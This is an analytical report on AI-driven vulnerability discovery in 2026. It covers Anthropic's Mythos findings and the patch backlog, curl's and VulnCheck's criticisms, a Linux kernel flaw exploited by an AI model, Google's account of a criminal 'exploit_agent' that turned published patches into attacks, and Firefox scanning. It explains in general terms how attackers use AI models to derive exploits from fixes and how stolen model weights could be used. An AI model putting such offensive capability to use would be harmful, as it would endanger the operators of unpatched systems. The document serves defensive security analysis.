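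The service's first delivery, on 5 November, contained 45 reported vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be real bugs with no notable security consequence. Three others were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and the model's proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about into correct code.

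The model was therefore right 91% or 11% of the time, depending on the definition. Stenberg said the reports were high in quality but described bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The 11% is also lower because his team had recently raised its standard for a low-severity flaw. The same disagreement could arise elsewhere, because the firms that review findings for Anthropic count a flaw as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

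Even a report of a harmless bug takes time to read, and Stenberg complained that AI-written reports are always too long. Two weeks after the delivery, eleven of the bugs were still open. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider its participation if the findings remained so trivial.

### VulnCheck's criticism

In November VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity criticized the whole project in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By his count Anthropic had found 37,966 flaws, put 7,349 of them in its public ledger and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months it had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. He had traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on two of them. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for a response when he published his article.

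VulnCheck makes its money by telling customers which vulnerabilities attackers use, so it has reason to judge whether a flaw matters by whether attackers are known to have exploited it. Garrity relies on public figures, but he interprets some of them too harshly.

The 217 are ledger entries labelled "fixed", while Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same day. A likely reason is that Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch. Garrity's own total of 442 also suggests 217 is too low, since a flaw usually gets a public catalogue entry around the time its fix appears.

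He also took the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that others had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug that it entered in the ledger twice, and it has a different way of recording flaws that others already knew about.

Two known attacks among 442 flaws is a small share, but only about 0.2% of all vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 had entered CISA's list by November. VulnCheck keeps a separate list, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that attackers consider the flaws Anthropic found less useful than others. Few attacks are also what we would expect if defenders were patching flaws before anyone attacked them.

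#### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic had already given reasons in May for the low number of patches. Most of its reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows before publication, and it expected many more patches to follow. It was probably missing some patches because maintainers often fix flaws without announcing them. It also conceded that its reports were adding work for people who already had too much to do.

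The first of these reasons, the disclosure window, can no longer explain the gap. The 90 days ran out in August for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group would still lack a known patch after more than five months. Maintainers may have fixed some of these flaws silently. Others were probably duplicates or harmless bugs, like most of those sent to curl, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without review. Still, Garrity is right that flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed.

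### What the ledger can show about a thief

The ledger is good evidence of what Anthropic found and when. For each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it contains a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by the date of the entry.

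It is much weaker evidence of protection. A thief with the same weights and a similar harness could rediscover many of the flaws that Anthropic has reported, and only 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch by November. In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, the defenders had fixed half of what they found, a much larger share than open-source maintainers have fixed, and most of the flaws the thief could use were still ones the defenders already knew about.

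More than a fifth of the ledger's entries are bugs that Anthropic's models had found more than once. These duplicates make it more plausible that a thief's copy of a model would find the same bugs again. They don't reliably show how often it would, because some may come from a single search in which one bug caused several different crashes.

However, the number of unpatched reports overstates what the thief could use. If other projects resemble curl, most of the low-rated findings are worthless to an attacker. The serious ones are useful, but maintainers tend to patch them first. The count also excludes the partners' private code, where repairs have probably gone fastest.

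Anthropic could measure the protection directly by running the April version of Mythos Preview on the current releases of the same projects and counting the serious flaws it still finds. If it found far fewer than it did in April, a copy stolen then would have lost much of its value.

The unpatched findings are also worth stealing. Anthropic holds descriptions of thousands of open flaws, many with instructions for reproducing them. An intruder who could copy its model weights might copy these too, as the intruder at F5 took that company's list of flaws.

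### What could relieve the shortage

#### Patches written by AI

Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, according to Anthropic's June announcement. Claude Security also drafts a patch for each flaw it validates, which a person must approve before it takes effect, as Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes. The 2,100 patches in three weeks are the best evidence that this works, at least for companies with staff to approve them.

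The evidence from curl is less encouraging. Stenberg found a few of the proposed patches almost exactly right, but more often someone had to study the report and write the fix. AI can save a maintainer much of the typing, but typing was seldom the slow part. The patch that would have created a vulnerability shows why a maintainer can't simply accept every patch. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks. It also reports that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks did so, but that figure covers code generation in general, so it is weak evidence of how often a repair goes wrong.

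#### Reports without human review

Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner on 8 October to get around its own shortage of reviewers. Open-source projects that sign up receive regular free scans, and the model's reports go straight to them. In a trial of an early version, professional testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical, from 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

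That is far better than curl's 11%, mainly because the trial covered only findings rated serious, while Anthropic had rated all but one of curl's as low. Help Net Security also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He added that an engineer can immediately verify a report that includes a working exploit. The scanner could save a lot of time if Anthropic sent only findings with working exploits.

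The service currently gets reports to maintainers sooner but leaves them to do the validation. Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with their serious reports, so it does little for the understaffed projects where a thief would be most likely to succeed. It also sets no 90-day deadline for unvalidated findings, which is considerate to volunteers but means a flaw can stay open indefinitely. Demand was still high. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026) reports 116 applications by the time of the announcement, and Root.cz's *Anthropic má bezplatný test zranitelností pro open source software* soon afterwards put the number at about 240.

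#### Money and volunteers

At the launch Anthropic donated $2.5 million to security programmes through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year, this $4 million would pay for 20 of them for one year, to serve all the projects that depend on these organisations. The credits for using the model were worth up to 25 times as much. In August Anthropic added $35 million for open-source security, also in credits. Partners and maintainers can use credits to search for flaws and write patches, but not to pay people to review the results. It is too early to say how many fixes any of this money has produced.

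The curl team has had some success with an approach that requires almost no extra resources. On 20 October it began handling reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and repair them. By late November more than 200 people had contributed code to curl during 2026, already a record. Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, November 21, 2026*, credits the public reports with giving newcomers more places to start. Many of them use AI tools for part of the work.

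Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their contributions, so some of the work has only shifted to review. Attackers can also read the public reports, so the team still handles the more serious flaws in private.

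## What a published fix tells an attacker: a Linux network flaw of October 2026

Clearing the backlog also carries a risk, because fixes are public. A thief who never found a flaw can learn where it is from the fix, then attack machines that don't have the fix yet. Defenders took this risk in October 2026 with a serious Linux flaw that Anthropic had found.

### CVE-2026-98432, from fix to installation

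CVE-2026-98432 is a memory error in the Linux kernel code that sets up network connections. An attacker with no account on a server can use it to crash the server or, in some configurations, take full control of it. All 948 flaws in OpenAI's kernel search, by contrast, require an account. CNews' *В ядре Linux найдена крайне опасная «дыра» 10-летней давности* (2026) traces the error to a kernel version from January 2016.

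Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, published on 27 October 2026, describes five attacks that an unreleased research model built against widely used software, one of which used this flaw. Anthropic did not release the exploit. But kernel developers had already committed the fix on 5 October, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*. Most companies couldn't install it then, because they get Linux from a distributor, such as Red Hat or Canonical (the maker of Ubuntu), that prepares its own version of each fix.

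| Date in 2026 | Days since the fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 0 | Kernel developers commit the fix |
| 15 October | 10 | The flaw's catalogue entry appears |
| 27 October | 22 | Anthropic announces that its model has written a working exploit |
| 31 October | 26 | Ubuntu and Red Hat still list their systems as vulnerable; Amazon, Oracle, Debian and SUSE have fixes |
| 1 November | 27 | Red Hat publishes its fixes |
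| 2 November | 28 | Canonical is still testing its fix for most Ubuntu versions |
| Late November | about 50 | Ubuntu's fix is out too |

Canonical waited because it tests such fixes on more than 2,000 servers and devices, according to Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432*, which added that customers who do their own testing could install this one early. Red Hat had put off its fix, according to *ИИ Claude взломал ядро Linux за 53 минуты* (2026). It rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10 because an attack depends on timing that is hard to get right, while the kernel's developers rated it 9.8. Anthropic's finished exploit nevertheless took over a test server in about 53 minutes, not counting the time the model took to write it. Red Hat released its fixes five days after Anthropic announced this result, and the announcement may have changed Red Hat's view of the risk.

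Hackaday reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that accept the kind of connection Anthropic's exploit used. His count doesn't show how many of them lacked the fix. He also saw scanning that seemed to look for this flaw. Many owners may not have known their servers were exposed, because programs written in the Go language accept such connections by default, as LWN's *Remote code execution on Linux systems with multipath TCP* points out.

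No one had reported mass exploitation by late November. Hackaday had seen none in the first days of the month and suggested that the flaw might be harder to exploit than its score implies. TecAdmin, writing later, knew of no public exploit.

This is good news about the attackers of October 2026, but they didn't have Anthropic's research model. A thief with a copy could have started from the public fix on 5 October, 27 days before Red Hat's customers could protect themselves. The thief would also have had good reason to break into a few chosen servers quietly rather than attack the other two million.

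### Why a fix is easier to search than a program

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines changed. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* likens this to a game of spot the difference and relays Google's explanation of why it suits AI. A model working from a fix mainly has to read the two versions and the maker's notes, while a model looking for a zero-day has to search widely through a program.

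The fix for CVE-2026-98432 changed four lines, while OpenAI's agents had to read 2.8 million lines to find their kernel flaws. The difference in effort is smaller than that, because each kernel release contains thousands of other changes and the thief has to pick out the ones that matter. A model can do that sorting too, and from 15 October the catalogue entry publicly identified this fix.

Saving the thief money is probably the smaller part of how a published fix helps, since a model could already find and exploit a kernel flaw for $1,280 on average. The fix helps more when it reveals a flaw that the thief's model would almost never have found. In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, the thief found 72 flaws and the defenders found 122, including 60 of the thief's. Before the defenders publish any fixes, the thief can use all 72 on any machine. If they publish fixes for all 122,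 a machine with every fix installed is exposed to only the 12 flaws that the defenders missed, but a machine with none installed is exposed to 134, because the fixes reveal 62 flaws that the thief had missed.

The figure of 134 is based on the assumption that the thief's model can turn every fix into an exploit. This overstates the model's ability, since Mythos succeeded with only a little over half of the known kernel flaws it tried.

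A thief can also learn from a fix where similar flaws may be, and those flaws would work even against people who have installed the fix. LWN warned of this in its coverage of CVE-2026-98432. In November researchers disclosed another flaw in the kernel's network connection code, which lets a stranger crash a server. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* describes it together with a flaw that lets a customer who rents part of a cloud server read and change the whole machine's memory. The cloud flaw came from an incomplete fix in 2022. Kernel developers had released fixes for both flaws by 25 November, but Ubuntu and Red Hat were once again still preparing theirs.

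### An operation without a human

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in mid-November with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes criminals working this way. Google's analysts had found a server left open to the internet that ran a system named exploit_agent. The system compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

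Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case her group had identified in which attackers automated everything from finding the flaw to breaking in. As recently as March, Mandiant had written that it did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

It is hard to tell how well the system worked. A comment in one of its files described it as a pilot. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have been stolen without the AI-written exploits. Help Net Security doesn't report how long an exploit took to produce or what it cost, so the best cost figure is still the one for Mythos, which turned a known kernel flaw into an exploit for less than $2,000.

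Like a thief with a stolen model, the operator ran some of the models on local machines, where no provider could cut them off. The others were frontier models that the operator used through providers' services, and the providers could have closed those accounts.

Other attacks also suggest that operators can have only days to respond. In August, attackers targeted hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a printer management program. They began four days after the flaws became known, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, and the security firm GreyNoise thought they had probably used a language model. In November, attackers were using a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH within days of its disclosure, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, Hackaday reports.

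IT-Administrator also reports Google's figures, which show that the numbers of disclosed flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-day exploits rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although there were 22 in August alone. This fits Google's view that AI helps more with known flaws, but the two comparisons cover different periods. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers still go after known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. He also urged companies to defend themselves with AI agents, which Google sells.

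Many attempts fail. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, patched two serious flaws on 21 October, hundreds of AI-written exploits appeared online that didn't work. Defenders still had to spend time checking each one. A thief with a frontier model and a good harness would test exploits privately and discard the ones that didn't work.

### Machines that stay unpatched

Installing a fix on a server can take minutes, but a kernel fix takes effect only after a restart, and companies don't like to restart busy machines. Company networks are harder to fix because one program may be installed in many places. When Oracle fixed Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, companies had to replace every copy of that software, including those packed inside other applications. Hackaday notes that the usual tools for listing a company's third-party code don't find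 this software. Appliance makers add another delay because they must first build the fix into their own products. Security NEXT's *Linuxカーネル、IPv4のTCP接続処理に深刻な脆弱性* (2026) links to a report that QNAP, which makes storage and network devices, was still preparing an update for one product line after PHP had released its fixes.

Industrial equipment can run for decades with little attention. In October attackers forced the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets to defrost, and France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck then published 14 flaws in one of the four families of controllers that the attackers had compromised. Each flaw gives an attacker full control. Hackaday doesn't say that the attackers used AI or these 14 flaws, but the case shows that states attack equipment that its owners don't think of as a computer.

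Some devices will never get a fix because their makers have discontinued them and no longer issue patches. Help Net Security's *Week in review* reports that researchers at the security firm Forescout found flaws in such devices while testing whether publicly available AI models could find flaws on a small budget. It also reports that the firewall maker SonicWall told customers to replace an old generation of its products immediately.

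Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use "trailing-edge" for organisations that depend on old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. Many of these organisations spend little on security because they guess that attackers won't bother with them. Murphy and Stone concede that this may have been a sensible guess while each attack took skilled labour, but with AI an additional attack takes little of it. They also argue that matching the speed of today's best defenders won't be enough, because exploits will arrive sooner too. They argue from incentives, not measurements, but exploit_agent is close to what they predicted.

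A stolen snapshot loses little of its usefulness against such organisations. The defenders' newer models can find flaws that the snapshot would have missed, but they protect a machine only if its operator installs the fixes, which the thief can also read. If a newer model found 200 more flaws in the earlier example, all of them new to the thief, the thief's total on the machine without any fixes could rise from 134 to 334, even though the stolen model hadn't improved. Some of the new flaws may be too difficult for the snapshot to exploit, but the exploits it has already written will keep working for as long as the machine remains unpatched.

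### How few flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit very few known flaws. Only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 were on CISA's list of exploited flaws by November. Hackaday reports that VulnCheck, which looks for exploitation more widely, counts 1,363 out of 100,000, nearly seven times as many but still only 1.4%.

These figures suggest that attackers were not short of flaws. If they used so few of the tens of thousands available, a model that supplies thousands more might not lead to many more break-ins.

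They are weaker evidence about a thief, because a state that picks its targets carefully may go unnoticed for a long time. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages companies' virtual machines, for more than two months before a fix came out. The flaw was very useful to the group during that time, though it wasn't on anyone's list of flaws to patch.

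The percentages also depend on how many flaws defenders find. If AI doubles the number of catalogued flaws and the number attackers exploit rises by 50%, the exploited share falls. That share is also a poor measure of harm, because attackers can use a single flaw in thousands of break-ins.

The share is low partly because studying a fix, writing an exploit and finding victims used to be expensive. Attackers with limited staff concentrated on flaws that gave them access to many valuable machines. A thief whose model does that work for a few thousand dollars could afford to exploit a flaw that affects only one organisation. It is unknown whether thieves would bother, since they can often get in for less with stolen passwords.

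### Shorter or longer secrecy

Defenders can change how long they keep a flaw's details secret. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give makers 90 days to release a fix and users up to 30 more days to install it before publishing the details. According to Hackaday, the team is dropping the extra 30 days and will cut the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It now assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears, in which case withholding the details afterwards protects few people. Starting with reports it makes in January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because it thinks another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug.

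That reasoning is strongest for easy flaws, because the thief has probably found many of them already and keeping them secret does little good. Keeping a hard flaw secret helps a good deal if makers use the time to prepare. Anthropic's new limits depend on how serious a flaw is, not on how hard it was to find, so a serious flaw that only the newest model could find will get the shorter period.

Anthropic also plans to give maintainers 30 more days for old reports that are past the 90-day deadline before publishing them. The thief will then be able to read descriptions of any serious flaws that maintainers haven't fixed.

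If Red Hat and Canonical had received the fix for CVE-2026-98432 privately and finished testing it before it became public, their customers could have installed it on the first day. But more people would have had to keep the secret for longer, and two other flaws leaked early that autumn, both found by the research firm Calif. Details of the first, PHP2Shell, leaked in October before the agreed date, so PHP had to rush its release. US authorities later confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Word of the second, Java4Shell, leaked in November, and Oracle published its fix the same afternoon only because the fix was nearly ready.

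### Faster releases and automatic updates

OpenSSH has chosen to release more often, which shortens the time during which a fix exists but users can't get it. It also leaves less time for testing. Experts and US officials told Reuters that rushed patches were probably behind a series of outages at airlines, banks and other workplaces, according to Hackaday. Microsoft's worldwide outage in mid-November is a less clear example, because the faulty July fix that caused it had run for more than three months without trouble. A few more weeks of testing might not have caught the problem. Canonical now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them, so each customer can choose between staying exposed for longer and risking a faulty patch.

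Automatic updates most help people who would otherwise delay installing a fix, but whoever controls the update channel can send them anything. On 29 October somebody put a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the code editor Cursor's marketplace. Users with automatic updates received it without doing anything. Cursor said that at most 5,000 had installed it in the roughly eleven hours before it disappeared. For most home and office machines, this risk is smaller than the risk of staying unpatched for months. A factory or hospital, where a bad update could stop equipment, has more reason to test updates first.

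### Protection without a patch

Operators who can't patch can sometimes block the attack instead. For CVE-2026-98432, Red Hat and AlmaLinux published firewall rules that drop a kind of traffic the attack needs and almost nobody else uses. Others advised switching off the feature that Anthropic's exploit relied on. Ubuntu objected that the flaw doesn't depend on that feature, and called security updates the only appropriate protection. Switching the feature off would have stopped the only known exploit, but a thief with the same model could have written one that didn't need it.

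General protections can stop an attack even if nobody knew about the flaw beforehand. For example, a website can restrict which servers its visitors' browsers load code from. In November an attacker added malicious code to scripts that 178 organisations loaded from Optimizely, a company that tests website designs. This restriction blocked the attack at 24 of the affected sites, but 68 had no such restriction and 50 had one that let the code through. Most organisations hadn't set up the protection properly, because of the same lack of attention that keeps them from patching.

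Monitoring may help more for now. Google found that the AI frameworks attackers use are fast but leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier. The owner of a device that will never get a fix can take it off the internet or replace it. SonicWall advised its customers to do both, and they have to pay for the new firewall.

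## Newer models on the same code: Firefox

Defenders' advantage should grow after a theft, because they keep receiving better models while the thief's copy stays the same. Firefox is the best place to look for this effect because repairs and updates are delayed less there than elsewhere. Its maker, Mozilla, pays engineers to repair it, and the browser normally updates itself, so most users don't wait for an administrator to schedule a restart.

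Defenders used several models to search Firefox for vulnerabilities during 2026, and Mozilla and the AI companies published many of the results. Nobody has published results from running an old model on the repaired browser, so we can only estimate how much a thief with that model would still find.

### From 22 flaws to 271

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search the browser's public source code. After 20 minutes the model reported a memory error in the part that runs websites' JavaScript. By the time the team had confirmed the error and sent it to Mozilla, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. It went through nearly 6,000 files in two weeks, which The Hacker News (2026) dates to January, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities,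 14 of them high-severity. Those 14 equalled almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies a total of a little over 70 that year.

Mozilla then built its own harness and received an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security bugs fixed across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

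For later releases, the best figures are counts of entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, regardless of who found the flaws. The counts in the table come from Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026) for Firefox 152, an advisory by Mozilla (2026) for Firefox 154, Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* for Firefox 159 and Hackaday for Firefox 160. The row for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's security model, comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

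| Release | Date in 2026 | Flaws or entries | High / moderate / low | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 148 | Late February | 22 flaws | 14 / 7 / 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Firefox 150 | 21 April | 271 flaws | 180 / 80 / 11 | Early Mythos Preview |
| Firefox 152 | 16 June | 42 entries | | Everyone |
| Firefox 154 | 18 August | 58 entries | 19 / 27 / 12 | Everyone, including 5 from OpenAI |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 entries | 108 / 52 / 7 | Everyone, including 102 from Mozilla and 41 from OpenAI |
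| Several releases | Announced in early November | 81 flaws | All high | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Firefox 160 | November | Almost 100 entries | | Everyone |

The number of catalogue entries is a poor guide to how many flaws remain. In Firefox 150, three entries covered 316 bugs that Mozilla had found itself. The 58 entries for Firefox 154 include four that also group together bugs Mozilla found, without stating how many. By Firefox 159, Mozilla had started giving each memory error its own entry, according to Tamindir. The 42 entries in June could therefore represent more repaired flaws than the 167 in October.

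The releases also cover different periods. Starting with Firefox 151, Mozilla set aside three dates between major releases for smaller updates (*Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*), so many fixes reach users outside the releases in the table. Starting with Firefox 155, Mozilla cut the time between major releases to two weeks (*Firefox new release cadence and what to expect*, 2026).

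Firefox 159 and 160 are the fairest pair to compare, since each covers two weeks and Mozilla probably counted both the same way. The number of entries fell from 167 to almost 100. But 41 of the 167 came from OpenAI, perhaps in one batch, and two releases are too few to establish a decline.

### Model, harness, compute or new code

In Firefox 148, Mozilla fixed flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. In Firefox 150, it fixed about twelve times as many that Mythos had found. Anthropic cited this increase as evidence of Mythos's capabilities, but the model was not the only thing that had changed.

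Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and better techniques for directing them. Its harness runs many copies of a model, gives each a file to search and asks for a test case that demonstrates any flaw it finds. Techzine adds that a second model reviews the first one's findings. Mozilla first used this harness with the older Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox, which limits what a website's code can do to the rest of the computer. Mozilla found many previously unknown flaws, although Anthropic had already spent two weeks searching with the same model. So the harness, or just more searching, must account for part of the increase.

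The new model probably accounts for much of it too. Mozilla reports that better models improved every step in the same harness, from spotting a flaw to proving and explaining it. It gives no counts for two models on the same code, but its breakdown of April's fixes is a rough substitute. Mythos found about 308 of the 423 bugs, and other models in the harness found about 37. However, Mozilla may have run Mythos far more than the others, or fixed most of the others' finds in earlier months.

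OpenAI's kernel searches better isolate the model's effect. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that OpenAI used the same search tool for both models. If so, an improved tool can't explain the increase from 166 exploits to 948 on 2.4 times the budget.

Compute is the hardest cause to judge in Firefox's case, because neither Mozilla's account nor Anthropic's gives the cost of either search. New code is the easiest to dismiss, because most of what Mythos found was probably already in the browser when Opus searched it. Only two months passed between Firefox 148 and Firefox 150, and the dozen bug reports in Mozilla's published sample include one 15-year-old flaw and one 20-year-old flaw.

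The amount of available labour also limited the totals. The figure of 271 is the number of flaws Mozilla had repaired in time for one release, and more than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. A smaller team with the same model would have reported fewer flaws.

The mix of severities barely changed. About 64% of the flaws that Opus found were high severity, compared with 66% of those that Mythos found. Mythos apparently found more flaws at every severity level.

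### Mozilla's claim that the flaws will run out

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in April that the browser's defects are finite and that defenders "can finally find them all". Before AI, he argued, automated tools missed flaws that an expert could find by reading the code for months. This favoured attackers, who could spend months on a single flaw. He said Mythos could find every type of flaw that people can, so defenders could now find them with much less work. He also said an elite researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos had found. For that reason, and because people design Firefox in parts that they can reason about, he doubted that future models would discover entirely new kinds of flaws.

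His argument concerns the kinds of flaws in Firefox, but a program can contain many flaws of a familiar kind. In May Mozilla conceded that it had not yet found all of Firefox's flaws. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 new high-severity flaws, more than Mozilla fixed in all of 2025, even though several generations of models had already searched the code.

Holley may still be right about how the search ends, since 81 is less than half of the 180 high-severity flaws that Mythos found. But that drop doesn't measure how far the number of remaining flaws has fallen, because OpenAI ran the later search, at an unknown cost, and some of the 81 flaws may be in code that Mozilla added after April.

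Holley also acknowledged in a footnote that he could be wrong. He warned that code written with AI might become too complex for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding bugs could then grow as fast as models' ability to find them.

### Emptying the old model's supply

To defeat a thief who has stolen an old model, defenders only need to fix the flaws that model can find. If a newer model finds nearly all of these along with many others, fixing what it finds also removes most of the flaws the thief could use. New discoveries, such as the 81 in Firefox, help the thief only if the stolen model could have made them too, or if the thief learns about them from the published fixes. Newer models could therefore keep finding flaws for years while the stolen model finds almost none.

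Suppose the stolen model can find 400 flaws in a program. The defenders' newer model finds 380 of them, and users have installed 90% of the fixes. This closes 342 flaws. The thief still has the other 58, because the newer model missed 20 and users haven't installed the fixes for 38.

The 58 is an average and may not describe any actual user. If nine users in ten install every fix and the tenth installs none, the thief has 20 usable flaws against each of the nine and 400 against the tenth, which averages to 58. The defenders' newer model has then removed 95% of the danger from the old one for users who keep Firefox up to date, but none of it for those who never update.

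#### Scanning new code before release

Programmers also add new flaws. If each release adds 15 that the stolen model could find, the roughly 26 major releases Firefox now has each year would add 390, almost as many as the program had at the start. The table compares three policies over that year, on the assumption that the newer model again finds 95% of the new flaws and the developers fix everything it finds.

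| Treatment of new code | Flaws each release leaves for the thief | Thief's total after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | 15 | 448 |
| Scan after release, with 90% of the fixes installed | 2.2 | 115 |
| Scan before release | 0.75 | 78 |

If nobody scans the new code, the thief ends the year with more flaws than before the defenders started. Scanning before release works best because users never receive the flaws it catches. They don't need to install a fix, and studying the correction doesn't help a thief attack a released version. The middle row is a little too favourable because it ignores the days or weeks between a release and its fixes.

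In May, Mozilla planned to scan each change to the code as programmers added it, and expected this to work at least as well as searching file by file. Each scan should cost little to run, since it covers only the new change.

Outsiders can read changes to Firefox's code at the same time as Mozilla. After duplicate reports increased and some researchers found flaws before its internal tools did, Mozilla changed its reward programme for reporting flaws to reserve seven days for its own automated searches. A thief could search the changes too, but would gain little from a flaw that Mozilla removes before the release.

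Public code also exposes fixes before all users have installed them. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* reports a controlled test in which an open-weight model wrote Firefox exploits from such published fixes.

### Whether the newer model finds what the old one found

The example's figure of 380 out of 400 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the newer model found only 280 of the 400, the thief would have 148 flaws left instead of 58.

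Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 older versions of Firefox and asked it to find flaws that people had already discovered in them. It found a high percentage, although some may have been in its training data. To get an actual figure, someone could run Mythos on Firefox 147 in the same way and count how many of the 22 flaws found by Opus it also finds. But the longer those flaws have been public, the more likely they are to be in a newer model's training data.

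April's fixes don't settle the question either. About 115 of the 423 bugs came from outside researchers, other models or older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Mozilla's breakdown assigns each bug to only one source. Mythos may have been able to find many of the 115 too, and some were probably on Mozilla's list before Mythos began searching.

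The kernel search shows that a new model finds many flaws that others have already found. Clubic cites a report in *Fortune* that 588 of the 948 flaws GPT-6 Cyber exploited were previously unknown, so people already knew about the other 360. But these figures don't show how many known flaws the model missed.

A stronger model can also miss something that a weaker one reports. Sanfilippo, writing as antirez, found this with the OpenBSD flaw. But the weak models didn't understand that flaw well enough to write an exploit, so a thief without an expert to follow up such a report would gain little from it.

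Harnesses probably leave larger gaps. Mozilla treats a crash in a special test version of Firefox as strong evidence of a memory error, but many flaws never cause a crash. The entries for Firefox 154 include seven failures to keep websites isolated from each other, four ways around the rule that stops one site from reading another's data, and three ways to trick a user into clicking on the wrong thing. Individual researchers reported 12 of these 14, and Mozilla's fuzzing team reported the other two. A thief who used the stolen model to look for flaws like these might find some that a search for crashes had missed, even if the defenders had a much better model.

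Defenders can depend less on the newer model by also running the old one. If a developer learns which model someone has stolen, it can offer defenders that model for an extra search. Mozilla already uses several models in one harness, so adding another would take little effort. A software maker that uses only the newest model has to trust that it finds everything the old one did.

### What a Firefox flaw is worth to a thief

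A single serious flaw in Firefox usually isn't enough to take over a computer. An attacker who gains control of the code that displays a website is still inside the sandbox and needs a second flaw to get out. By Tamindir's count, only 13 of the 167 entries for Firefox 159 describe a sandbox escape. Mozilla's own team found 12 of those, and none of OpenAI's 41 entries describes one.

If the 58 flaws left in the example had the same mix, four or five would be sandbox escapes. Finding and fixing those would be far less work for defenders than finding and fixing every flaw in the browser. It would also make the other 53 or 54 flaws much less useful to the thief, unless the thief could escape the sandbox through a flaw in the operating system.

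Mozilla can also block a whole route of attack at once. Researchers had found several ways out of the sandbox by tampering with objects that the browser's more privileged code relies on. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing the flaws one by one. It later saw in its logs that the AI models had tried this route many times and failed. Such a change works against old and new models, and it also protects against flaws on the same route that nobody has found yet.

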